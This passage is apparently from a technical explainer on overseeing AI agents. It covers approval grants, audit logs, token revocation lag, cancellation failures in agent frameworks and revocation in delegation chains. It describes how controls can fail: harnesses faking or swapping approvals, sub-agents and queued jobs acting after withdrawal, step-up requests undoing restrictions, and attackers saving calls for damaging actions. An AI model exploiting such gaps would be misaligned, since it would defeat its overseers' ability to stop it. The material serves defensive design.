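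Zhao invented the March records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent. A proper test would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, which may be "undecidable".

### Why a click is weaker than a grant

Alvarez's account confirmed email tx-23 in the agent's chat window, but the email still violated the policy because under P-7 a click is not enough without a grant from the authorization server. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues has the same rule.

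The confirmation is weak evidence because the agent's own software wrote it. A faulty harness could record a click that never happened, or show Alvarez one attachment and send another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on *approval laundering*, in which the software carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

To grant permission, Alvarez signs in to the authorization server, which records the approval, the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent cannot edit that record. If the agent replaces the contract with the complete folder after the approval, the gateway's hash of the attachment won't match the one in the grant. The gateway can also compare the hashes before delivery and refuse the email, so the record can prevent a violation as well as prove one. Firms already handle payments similarly when one person approves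 a payment, another makes it, and the approval is recorded independently.

Zhao also proves that a confirmation in the agent's log can never support the claim by itself. The argument about two histories with the same records applies here too, because the agent's log could contain the click even if nobody approved the email, and the independent records would be the same either way. An approval recorded by the authorization server is also insufficient if it omits the recipient, because Alvarez may have approved a different address.

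### Approving one email or a batch

If a policy requires a person to approve every email, that person may approve them without thinking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

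Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A long series of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, so the user has little to judge.

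An email prompt that names the recipient and the document is easier to understand than a command, but it may still leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a prompt to send a memo to the right lawyer looks harmless to someone who does not remember that the memo is confidential.

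Zhao proposes letting a person approve a limited batch. Suppose the lawyer needs twelve contracts. The employee signs in to the authorization server, sees the twelve documents and the one recipient, and approves them all in one decision instead of twelve. The grant contains twelve hashes, so the gateway and a later auditor can still check each email. If the agent adds a thirteenth document or changes a word in one of the contracts, no hash matches and the agent has to ask again.

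This works only for documents that already exist. If the agent writes a summary during the task, nobody can calculate its hash beforehand, so the employee has to approve the summary afterward or accept a grant that does not fix its contents. She could also approve a list of twelve documents as carelessly as twelve prompts, and Zhao did not test whether people read batches more closely. Leaving the decisions to software is also risky. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems failed to stop some actions that went too far when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

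A firm can check whether its approvers pay attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long they take to decide and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends giving them test proposals that contain a serious error and blocking these before they take effect. If the employee approves a test email to the wrong lawyer, the firm should have less confidence in her other approvals. When approval is only a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm's policy states.

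Even good results in these tests would not show what Alvarez understood when approving email tx-19. The grant shows that a signed-in account approved a recipient and a fingerprint, but not whether Alvarez opened the document or knew why the lawyer needed it. The records can establish that email tx-23 broke the firm's policy, but whether Alvarez, the firm or a software supplier is legally responsible for the harm depends on the law and on facts outside the logs.

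### What developers disclose about their logs

To check a claim like the one about March, a customer first needs to know which records an agent produces. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the index, collected public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Ten of the agents give users a detailed trace of their actions and the model's visible reasoning. Another six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many business agents, the public documents do not make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 either have no usage monitoring or notify users only when they reach a usage limit.

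Even a detailed trace may be poor audit evidence. The index records how users can see an agent's actions, for example live or in a recording afterwards, but none of its 45 fields covers whether logs are protected against alteration, how long a developer keeps them, or whether anyone outside the harness keeps a second record. The index therefore cannot show how many of the 30 agents would produce enough evidence to settle the March claim.

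Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests so that the receiving website can verify where they came from. A website that keeps these signatures can later show that a request came from ChatGPT Agent and not from a person, a distinction the auditor could not make for the fourth email.

The agents may have better logs than the index suggests. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but 23% responded, and the companies behind only four of the 30 agents gave substantive comments. Developers may also have changed their products since the end of 2025.

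Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an *Auditability Card*, a short form that covers which actions and phases an agent records, which policies someone can check from those records, whether the records show who was responsible, how the developer protects them and what happens when logs are missing. Without such a card, a buyer has to ask the supplier which records exist, who writes each one and whether the buyer's auditor can obtain them. If the supplier advertises "tamper-proof logs", Zhao advises asking which record the agent does not write.

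## How fast can a running agent's permission be changed or withdrawn?

Suppose the manager finds out at 11:00 that the example agent has emailed a stranger, and decides to withdraw its permission to send mail. The agent is in the middle of a task, and its harness holds an access token that is valid until noon. The agent can keep sending until the gateway in front of the mail tool refuses that token. The *revocation lag* is the time from the manager's decision until every enforcement point refuses the permission.

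The lag exists because a token is a copy of an earlier decision. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares a token to data in a processor's cache, a local copy that can be out of date once the original changes. Here the original is the grant at the authorization server, which the manager can change within seconds. The rest of the lag depends on how the change reaches the gateway.

### Waiting for the token to expire

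Many access tokens are *self-contained*. The token lists what the agent may do and until when, and the authorization server signs it. The gateway can check the signature and the expiry time without contacting anyone, so a withdrawal takes effect as follows:

1. The authorization server issues an access token that lasts five minutes, together with a refresh token.
2. Every five minutes, the harness uses the refresh token to get a new access token.
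3. The manager withdraws the grant, and the authorization server refuses the next renewal.
4. The gateway accepts the last access token until it expires.

*Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) calls this *passive revocation*, because nobody has to notify the gateway. The lag is the token's full lifetime if the manager acts just after a renewal, and half that on average if she acts at a random moment.

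Short token lifetimes reduce the lag but increase the load on the authorization server. An agent that runs all day needs 24 renewals with one-hour tokens and 288 with five-minute tokens. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) identifies this load as the drawback of relying on short-lived tokens.

### Revoking the token at the issuer

OAuth has had a standard request for cancelling a token early since 2013. According to Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, it works like this:

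1. The harness sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address, along with its own credentials.
2. The server checks the credentials and confirms that it issued the token to this harness.
3. The server invalidates the token.
4. The server replies with the web status code 200. If it replies with 503, meaning that it is temporarily unavailable, the harness must assume that the token still works and may try again later.

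In this procedure, the software that holds the token requests its cancellation. That suits a user who uninstalls an app, but the manager shouldn't depend on a harness that an attacker may control. She can instead withdraw the grant through the authorization server's own controls. The standard permits this but doesn't describe how to do it.

The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If the manager revokes only the access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the harness can use it to get a new access token. If she revokes the refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, but only if it supports revoking access tokens. A 200 response doesn't confirm that a token was revoked, because the server also returns 200 for a token that was never valid, so an administrator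 who pastes in the wrong string may get the same response as one who succeeds.

Revoking a token at the authorization server also has no immediate effect on a gateway that checks self-contained tokens by itself, because the gateway does not consult the server's records. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that immediate revocation then needs some further communication between the two, which their standard does not define. The problem does not arise if the token is a *handle*, a reference that the gateway has to look up at the authorization server.

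### Asking the issuer at each use

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines a standard way to do this lookup:

1. The harness sends the gateway a tool call with the access token.
2. The gateway sends the token to the authorization server and identifies itself.
3. The server checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it and whether it is valid at this gateway.
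4. The server replies that the token is active or inactive. For an active token, it can add the scope, the agent, the person and the expiry time.
5. The gateway allows or refuses the call.

The authorization server should not disclose why a token is inactive, so the gateway's log can't show whether the token expired or the manager revoked it. An auditor has to check the authorization server's change record to find out.

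Introspection adds a request to the authorization server for every tool call. To reduce this load, the gateway may *cache* the reply, which means reusing it for a set time. A revoked token then keeps working until the cached reply expires. Richer advises designers to base this time on how sensitive the service is, and says that highly sensitive services can turn caching off. For the example agent, the firm could cache replies for reading the folder but look up the token again before every email.

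### Publishing a list of token statuses

With a *status list*, the gateway can download one list and use it to check many tokens. The authorization server gives each token a position in the list when it issues the token, and one or more bits at that position show whether the token is valid, invalid or suspended. The server compresses, signs and publishes the list. With one bit per token, a list of a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression.

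Status lists also protect privacy better than introspection, because the gateway can check a token without identifying it to the authorization server. However, a revocation takes effect only after the server publishes a new list and the gateway fetches it, so the two delays add up. If the server publishes a new list every five minutes and the gateway keeps each copy for five minutes, a token that the manager revokes just after publication could work for almost ten more minutes.

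As of November 2026, the specification by Looker and colleagues had passed its technical reviews and was with the editors who prepare IETF standards for publication.

### Pushing the news to the gateway

The authorization server can also notify the gateway as soon as something changes. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops digital identity standards, approved three specifications for sharing security events in real time. One, the Shared Signals Framework, covers how systems deliver security events to each other. Another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events about sessions already under way.

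For the example agent, the firm would first set up a connection for the gateway to receive events. When the manager withdraws the permission, the authorization server sends a `session-revoked` event. In the example in the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec August 2025* (2025), this event identifies the user, the device and the organisation, and includes the time and separate explanations for the administrator and the user. The gateway finds the matching sessions and refuses their next call.

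An event notifies the receiver but does not force it to act. OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* explains that the receiver can take appropriate measures after an event arrives, so the firm has to program the gateway to refuse the agent's calls and test that it does. The firm also has to decide how an event identifies a particular agent. If the event names only the employee, the gateway might end her own sessions along with the agent's.

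Products from different suppliers may not yet work together reliably. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) is meant to set the minimum features they need to share. The profile was close to approval, but the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

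### Limiting the number of calls

All the methods so far limit how long an agent can keep using a withdrawn permission, whereas a *call budget* limits how many times the agent can use it. The authorization server issues a credential that is good for, say, 50 calls. Once those are used up, the harness has to request a new credential, and the server refuses if the manager has withdrawn the grant.

A component outside the harness should count the agent's calls, because a faulty harness could miscount them. If the agent can reach the mail tool through several gateways, the gateways need a shared counter, or the agent could make 50 calls through each.

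### How many calls can follow a withdrawal?

Parakhin gives an upper limit for each method. Let $v$ be the number of calls that the agent makes per second, $T$ the lifetime of its token in seconds, $d$ the network delay before a pushed revocation takes effect, and $n$ the call budget. The number of calls $D$ after the withdrawal is then at most:

$$D_{\text{expiry}} \le v \times T \qquad D_{\text{push}} \le v \times d \qquad D_{\text{budget}} \le n$$

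The first two limits are speed multiplied by time. For the third, suppose the agent has used $k$ of its $n$ calls when the manager withdraws the grant. It can make $n - k$ more calls before the renewal fails, however fast it runs. If the gateway checks a token only every $c$ seconds, the limit is $v \times (d + c)$.

The table applies the formulas to an agent that makes ten calls a second:

| Method | Setting | Most calls after the withdrawal |
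|---|---|---|
| Expiry | One-hour token | 36,000 |
| Expiry | Five-minute token | 3,000 |
| Periodic check | Every 5 seconds, with a delay of 0.2 seconds | 52 |
| Pushed revocation | Takes effect after 0.5 seconds | 5 |
| Call budget | 50 calls | 50 |

Parakhin advises against giving an agent that makes more than about ten calls a second any credential whose only limit is an expiry time. An agent that waits for a model's response before each call is usually slower than that, but it can reach ten calls a second if it runs many sub-agents or writes a script that calls a service in a loop.

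Parakhin, the paper's only author and a data engineer at the identity-management software company Okta, tested the formulas in a simulation. In the main scenario, one agent makes 100 calls per time step, and someone withdraws its permission at the start. With a token that lasts 60 steps, the agent made 6,000 further calls. Checking every 23 steps reduced this to 2,400, pushed revocation with a five-step delay reduced it to 500, and a budget of 50 calls reduced it to 50.

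All ten runs of this scenario gave identical results because the agent's speed never varied and the program in effect multiplied the same numbers as the formulas. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real authorization servers. The ranking also depends on the settings. If one time step is a second, the simulated push takes five seconds. At ten calls a second, a push faster than that allows fewer calls than a budget of 50.

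The ranking changed in the other two scenarios. In the first of these, ten slower agents passed authority along a chain of three levels. The average number of calls after the withdrawal was 14.9 with pushed revocation, 29.9 with expiry, 32.3 with call budgets and 35.3 with periodic checks. Budgets did no better than expiry because slow agents take a long time to use them up. If the example agent sends two emails a day, a budget of 50 emails lasts 25 days. The firm can combine a budget with an expiry time, so that the permission ends at whichever limit the agent reaches first.

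In the remaining scenario, a program detected a sudden burst of calls and withdrew the permission automatically. The agents made an average of 16 further calls with a budget and 2,951 with expiry, which Parakhin presents as a 184-fold reduction. But the tokens lasted 3,000 steps and the simulation only 300, so no token could expire during the simulation. The agents made 10.8 further calls with periodic checks and 108 with pushed revocation, although pushed revocation had allowed fewer calls than periodic checks in the main scenario. Parakhin explains that the simulated push took ten steps to reach all the agents, while the next periodic check came within two.

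A smaller budget limits the damage further but requires more renewals. The harness has to renew the credential on 2% of calls with a budget of 50 and on 10% with a budget of 10.

### One call may be enough

All these limits restrict the number of calls, not the harm each call can do. The example agent can leak the whole folder in one email, so a budget of 50 calls does not prevent the leak. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker who controls an agent could save its remaining calls for the most damaging actions. For irreversible actions, such as sending confidential documents outside the firm, a grant that covers one recipient and one attachment protects better than a low call limit.

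Budgets also add up when an agent delegates work. Parakhin's limit of $n$ applies to each *capability*, meaning one permission held by one agent. If the main agent has a budget of 50 and starts four sub-agents with 50 calls each, the group can make 250 calls after the manager's decision. The main agent could instead divide its own 50 calls among the sub-agents, but then the authorization server has to track the total. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted calls as one of the two main gaps in current authorization systems. The formulas also leave out work that the agent had already queued or handed to others when the manager acted.

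### Delays that researchers have measured

Large cloud providers keep copies of their access rules on many servers, so a change takes time to reach all of the copies. Engineers call such a system *eventually consistent*. While the change spreads, a request may succeed at one server and fail at another.

The longest revocation delay measured so far is for Google API keys. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon created and deleted a key in each of ten trials over two days, then sent three to five requests a second with the deleted key. The last successful request came between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16 minutes. The decline was uneven across trials, with 79% of requests succeeding one minute after deletion in one trial and 5% in another. Leon works for the security company Aikido, which published the results on 21 May 2026, according to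 PPC Land.

Other credentials stopped working much sooner. The table includes a few timings from *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, in which one hobbyist tested four providers in February 2026.

| Provider | Change | Time until it took effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Deleting an ordinary API key | 8 to 23 minutes | Leon, ten trials |
| Google | Deleting a newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | Leon, brief test |
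| Google | Deleting a service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon, brief test |
| Google | Disabling a service account | About 5 seconds | Hobbyist |
| Amazon | Deleting an access key | About 4 seconds | Eduard Agavriloae's 2025 research, cited by Leon |
| Microsoft | Disabling a user account | 9 and 14 seconds | Hobbyist, two runs |
| Alibaba | Adding a rule that forbids everything | At least 6 seconds | Hobbyist, one run |

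These figures are best read as examples, not guarantees. The hobbyist also cites Microsoft documentation, according to which customers should expect delays of up to 15 minutes, far longer than those in the two runs. Restoring access can take time too. After the hobbyist re-enabled the Microsoft account, new logins failed for a while, which matters to a firm that wants to pause an agent only briefly.

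An agent making ten calls a second could attempt 13,800 calls with a deleted Google key in 23 minutes, although the servers would refuse some of them. During that time, Google's console displays a message that the key no longer works. Google closed Leon's report of the delay as "won't fix" and, as Leon understands its position, considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security fault. But the two faster Google credentials show that the company can revoke keys much sooner at the same scale.

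Leon recommends treating the deletion of such a key as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's use during that time. Successful requests appear under the key's own name, but Google's usage graph combines rejected requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label. So once the deletion has taken effect, a firm can't tell whether the agent is still trying to use this key or some old program is trying to use another.

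A firm that runs its own gateway can act faster, because the change has to reach only one place. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a prototype that checks an agent's permission before the agent changes anything in a cloud system. The broker polled a revocation service for updates every five seconds. After a withdrawal, it took an average of 2.6 seconds, and at most 5.2, to refuse all requests. This is roughly what one would expect, since a withdrawal can come at any point between two polls.

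*Optional Traps* (2026) tested automatic revocation. The researchers placed a decoy server beside a gateway on Google Cloud and gave a simulated attacker a valid token. When the attacker logged in to the decoy, an alert made the gateway block the attacker's client. The gateway recorded the revocation 13 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login, and refused the attacker's next request for data 76 milliseconds later. The whole sequence took at most 303 milliseconds from the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

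This was a single gateway on one small virtual machine, so it shows how fast revocation can be when the change doesn't have to reach other machines. The gateway blocked the attacker's client but did not cancel the token, so any other service that accepted the token would have kept accepting it until it expired or someone revoked it.

### Changing a permission in the middle of a task

Suppose the manager wants to restrict the agent without stopping it completely, so that it can finish its summary but from now on can email only the signed contract. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to intervene in this way while an agent is working.

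The quickest method is to change the rule at the gateway. The token stays the same, and the gateway checks the next email's attachment against the new rule. This works only if the gateway can identify attachments and every email passes through it. If the firm has several gateways, the permission is not narrowed until all of them have the new rule.

Changing a token's scope takes more steps. A self-contained token has its scope written into it, so the authorization server has to issue a new token with the narrower scope and revoke the old one. If it doesn't revoke the old one, the harness holds two valid tokens and can keep using the broader one. With introspection, the server can leave the token in place and return a narrower scope the next time the gateway checks it. Status lists are less suitable because they can mark a token as suspended or invalid but do not carry a new scope.

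CAEP's event for this purpose, `token-claims-change`, tells the receiver that details in a token have changed. The interoperability profile now under revision describes use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance, but none for this event. A firm that relies on pushed events to narrow an agent's scope should therefore test whether its products support `token-claims-change`.

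MCP's step-up requests can undo the manager's change. After she narrows the scope, the agent may still try to email the memo it had planned to send. The mail tool's server refuses, and the harness can then request the old permission. If the employee approves the request on a consent screen, the agent regains that permission. The authorization server therefore has to record the manager's decision as a limit that the employee cannot override, and refuse the step-up request.

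Adding an approval step is a milder change. The manager sets the gateway to hold every external email until a person approves its recipient and attachment at the authorization server. The agent can keep reading and summarising, and the manager can remove the step later without issuing new tokens. The change takes effect as soon as the gateway has the new rule. However, the agent may wait for hours if nobody is available, and the firm should decide in advance that an unanswered request counts as a refusal.

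The model may not adjust to the change at first, because it may have planned five emails before 11:00 and nothing in its context shows that the rules have changed. If the harness passes on the reason for the first refusal, the model can revise its plan instead of retrying the call or looking for another tool. Passing on the reason is a convenience rather than a safeguard, since the enforcement point has to refuse the call either way.

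### When the issuer cannot be reached

A network failure can cut the gateway off from the authorization server just when the manager withdraws a permission. The gateway then has to allow or refuse each call without current information about permissions. If it refuses calls, it *fails closed*, and if it allows them, it *fails open*.

| Method | What happens during the outage |
|---|---|
| Expiry | The agent works until its token expires and then stops, because the harness cannot renew it |
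| Introspection | The gateway can use a cached reply until it expires, and then has to fail open or closed |
| Status list | The gateway can use its last copy of the list until that expires, and then faces the same choice |
| Pushed events | No event arrives, and the gateway continues to accept the token |
| Call budget | The agent can use its remaining calls and then stops |

An outage is hardest to notice with pushed events, because a lost message looks the same as no withdrawal. The firm can send a test event every few seconds and have the gateway fail closed if the test events stop. Parakhin also warns that if the authorization server waits for every recipient to confirm a revocation, one offline recipient can hold up the whole process.

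Failing closed keeps a withdrawn permission from working, but it also stops every other agent behind the gateway. An attacker could therefore halt the firm's work by interrupting the connection. If the gateway fails open instead, the same interruption could let the attacker keep using a permission that the manager has withdrawn. Locks without a network connection pose a similar problem.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* describes a broker that relies on cached information for a short time after losing contact with the revocation service, then refuses requests. In 1,000 test cases of lost contact, it refused requests every time once the cached information had expired. With a five-second cache, a withdrawn permission cannot last much longer than five seconds during an outage, but a ten-second interruption is enough to stop legitimate work.

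The firm can choose differently for different actions. If the example agent reads the client's folder for another ten minutes, it learns little that it could not have read before, but nobody can get back a document emailed to the wrong person. The gateway could allow reading for ten minutes after it loses contact and refuse external emails immediately. The firm should set these rules before an outage and record each call that the gateway allowed without current information, so that someone can review it once the connection returns.

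## What can still happen after a permission is withdrawn?

Suppose the manager has withdrawn the example agent's permission. The harness has confirmed that it cancelled the task, the authorization server has revoked the token, and the agent's process has ended. Ten minutes later, the lawyer receives another email from the agent. The agent had queued it before the manager acted, and a separate mail program has only now sent it.

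Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, begin with a similar case, in which a queued message lets a remote program complete an action that the agent had reserved with an outside service. Such a *late effect* can occur even if every enforcement point refuses the agent's own token at once, because each sign that the agent has stopped covers only part of its work:

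| What the manager sees | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The cancellation succeeded | A service accepted the request to cancel, or tried to carry it out | Work in progress, sub-agents, messages already passed on |
| The process ended | One program stopped | Anything that the program had started elsewhere |
| The server revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, cached decisions, jobs that a service has already accepted |

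Zhu and Wang use the word *carrier* for anything that can preserve, pass on or use authority after the agent stops. The example agent could leave several behind:

- **Derived tokens.** The agent gave a sub-agent a narrower token of its own, which may remain valid when the original does not.
- **Sub-agents.** A helper on another machine is still working and has not heard about the withdrawal.
- **Scheduled jobs and queued messages.** The agent arranged for a summary to go out every Friday.
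- **Callbacks.** The agent asked a signing service to contact the mail program once the client signs, which then triggers an email.
- **Reservations.** A service has prepared an action and may complete it without checking the token again.

### Why a cancelled request may keep running

Cancelling a tool call asks the tool to stop, but the tool may be unable to. When a call takes too long, Model Context Protocol (2026) tells the harness to cancel it and stop waiting. Over a web connection, the harness does this by closing the stream on which it expected the response. It then cannot learn from that stream whether the tool completed the action, such as sending an email.

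The server receiving a cancellation also has some discretion. In its November 2025 rules, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that the server stop the work and send no response, but allows it to ignore a cancellation for a request it doesn't recognise. The server may not recognise a request because it hasn't arrived yet. In one of the official software kits for MCP, the request and the cancellation may travel over separate connections, and Model Context Protocol acknowledges that the cancellation can arrive first. The server may then ignore the cancellation and carry out the request when it arrives, even though the calling program has already reported the call as cancelled. This applies to the older way of sending cancellations. Newer clients close the connection instead.

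The same kit does not force a tool to stop. Model Context Protocol explains that a long-running tool has to check from time to time whether someone has cancelled the call. If the tool finishes anyway, the server suppresses its response. A mail tool could therefore still send the email, but the harness would not receive the confirmation it normally logs.

MCP also has *tasks*, which let a client start a long job and collect the result later. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) describes them as keeping a durable record of the job's state, so the job does not depend on an open connection. They began as an experimental feature, and Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension* proposes moving them out of the core protocol. According to Zhu and Wang, cancelling a task changes its recorded state, but the work itself may not stop immediately. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use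 to give tasks to other agents, likewise guarantees only an attempt to cancel.

A firm that takes "cancelled" to mean "nothing more will happen" is relying on a guarantee that neither protocol offers. Such a guarantee would often be false, because the email may already have been sent when the cancellation arrives.

### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Agent frameworks have controls for cancelling a run, limiting its duration or pausing it for a person's approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls prevent actions in six open-source frameworks. Each test was a small program with no language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. A tool added a line to an event log when a real tool would have sent an email or made a payment. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, then checked whether the line appeared after the stop.

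| Framework | Action after cancellation? | Action despite a timeout? | Action before a rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, on a separate thread | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, on a separate thread | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes, and the timeout message came only afterwards | It asks for review only after the action |
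| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results show what each framework does in a given set-up, not how often failures occur in use. In Python, a framework can interrupt a tool that regularly hands control back to it, but a tool on a separate thread keeps running. A firm could therefore make cancellation unreliable just by changing how a tool runs. The OpenAI framework avoids one such problem by not allowing its timeout to be set on a tool that it cannot interrupt. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a run, so Khan applied one from outside.

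The failures before a rejection happen when an agent does two things at once. One branch of its work asks the employee for approval while another sends an email. Only the branch that asked is paused, so the email has gone by the time the employee clicks "reject", however quickly she reacts.

Khan ran four models in LangGraph on three tasks, 100 times each, and an action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model requested the risky combination of actions, LangGraph carried it out before the approval decision.

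These rates come from tasks chosen because they tend to produce the combination. In a set of customer-service tasks, models usually requested lookups together and then took actions one at a time. But in five other tasks that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, and Khan reports no comparable rates for cancellations or timeouts. A LlamaIndex user has publicly reported the cancellation fault, describing a workflow that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

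Resuming a paused agent can also repeat an action. Both versions of LangGraph restart the interrupted step from its beginning, so an agent that emails a lawyer and then asks for approval in the same step will send the email twice. Temporal, a system that records completed steps so that programs can recover from crashes, avoided this repetition in Khan's tests, but it still allowed actions after cancellations and timeouts.

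Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. It holds actions during a pause, refuses them after a rejection or cancellation, and detects repeated ones. With the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and each write took about a millisecond longer. Like any enforcement point, the gate can stop only the actions that are routed through it.

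### Revocation down a delegation chain

Some tokens let an agent create a narrower token for a sub-agent without contacting the authorization server. This keeps delegation fast, but the server may have no record of the new token. If the sub-agent creates another token for its own helper, revoking the main agent's token leaves two more to find and revoke. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because there is no clear and immediate way to pass a withdrawal down a chain of tokens that agents created offline.

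Sub-agents that are temporarily offline make withdrawal harder. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that returns after its ancestor has lost permission and presents a record that was valid when it left. Zhu and Wang propose checking the whole chain of authority each time an agent acts. The mail gateway would trace the helper's permission back through the sub-agent and the main agent to the manager's grant, and refuse the email if any link has ended. Nobody has to find the helper first, but the gateway needs a current record of every link.

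Heartbeats are another way to limit the problem. Zhu and Wang cite Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026), a design in which credentials depend on regular renewal. If the controlling agent disappears or loses its permission, the renewals stop and the authority below it expires within a limited time. The design has the same drawbacks as a short token lifetime, and an email that the mail service accepted before the last heartbeat can still go out.

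### A sub-agent with two managers

A delegation chain becomes a graph when a sub-agent receives authority from more than one source. Suppose the firm authorises managers A and B to use the client's folder. Each of them separately lets a shared summariser read it, and the summariser passes that permission to a translator:

- firm → manager A → summariser → translator
- firm → manager B → summariser → translator

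Manager A now withdraws her grant to the summariser. A system that removes everything below the withdrawn grant would cut off the summariser and the translator, even though manager B still wants their work. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this *over-revocation*.

The opposite error is *under-revocation*. Suppose manager B never made a grant and the translator belongs to another company. Withdrawing manager A's grant should then stop both agents. If the firm revokes only the permissions in its own systems, it stops the summariser, but the translator can still act on the withdrawn grant.

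Liu and colleagues define the correct result with a formula. Let $G$ be the graph of grants, $e$ the withdrawn grant, and $\text{reach}(G)$ everyone to whom an unbroken path of grants leads from the firm. Those who should lose their authority are:

$$\text{Lost}(e) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

The backslash means "without". A program lists everyone with authority, removes the withdrawn grant, makes the list again, and finds who is only on the first list. An agent loses authority exactly when every path from the firm to that agent used the withdrawn grant. In the original example, both lists contain the managers, the summariser and the translator, so nobody loses authority. If manager B had not made its grant, the second list would contain neither the summariser nor the translator, so both would lose authority.

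| Situation | Who should lose authority | A faulty method | Who loses it under that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A withdraws her grant and B's remains | Nobody | Remove everything below the grant | Summariser and translator |
| A withdraws the only grant, and the translator is at another company | Summariser and translator | Revoke only within the firm | Summariser |
| A and B withdraw their grants together | Summariser and translator | Calculate each withdrawal separately on the old graph | Nobody |

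Two simultaneous withdrawals can cause an error that is easy to miss. If a program checks manager A's withdrawal first, it finds the path through manager B and revokes nothing. If it then checks manager B's withdrawal against the same old graph, it finds the path through manager A and again revokes nothing, so the permission remains after both managers have withdrawn it. To prevent this, the program has to remove both grants before it makes the second list, or at least update the graph after the first withdrawal.

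Liu and colleagues tested the method on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, running each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, an agent had more than one source of authority. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another valid source, and removing everything below the withdrawn grant would have cut the agent off every time. The formula preserved the agent in all 320 cases, as it must by definition. The experiment is more useful as evidence that shared agents arise in these workflows, but it does not show how common they are in companies.

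The formula assumes that one remaining grant is enough to keep a permission active. If the firm's policy requires both managers to agree, the summariser should stop as soon as either withdraws. Liu and colleagues also don't cover how notice of a withdrawal reaches each service, so their method determines whose permissions to revoke but not how quickly.

After manager A withdraws a grant, the summariser may still have authority from manager B and an unfinished job for manager A. If it finishes that job using manager B's grant, manager A's withdrawal has no effect. Zhu and Wang allow the job to continue only if it is newly authorized under manager B's grant, for the same operation and with no wider effects. The job's record must name the grant it now relies on.

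### Current permissions are too little to store

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm that stores only who has access now may not be able to tell who should keep it after a permission is revoked. Suppose that in each of two firms, agent 1 may export data and has passed that permission to agent 2. In the second firm, agent 2 also has a grant directly from the organisation. Both firms have the same list of current permissions, but when the organisation revokes agent 1's grant, agent 2 should lose access in the first firm and keep it in the second.

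The number of possibilities grows quickly. Suppose the organisation grants a permission to agent 1, agent 1 passes it to agent 2, and so on down to agent $N$. Someone could add direct grants that skip over one or more steps, and there are $N(N-1)/2$ possible shortcuts of this kind. Adding any of them changes nobody's current access, since everyone already has the permission through the chain. But each shortcut could become the only remaining support for an agent after later revocations. The same list of permissions can therefore hide at least

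$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

situations that call for different decisions later. With ten agents there are 45 possible shortcuts and about 35 trillion situations. Storing the difference is cheap, because it takes only one yes-or-no value per shortcut, or 45 bits. The firm just has to keep the individual grants and what each depends on.

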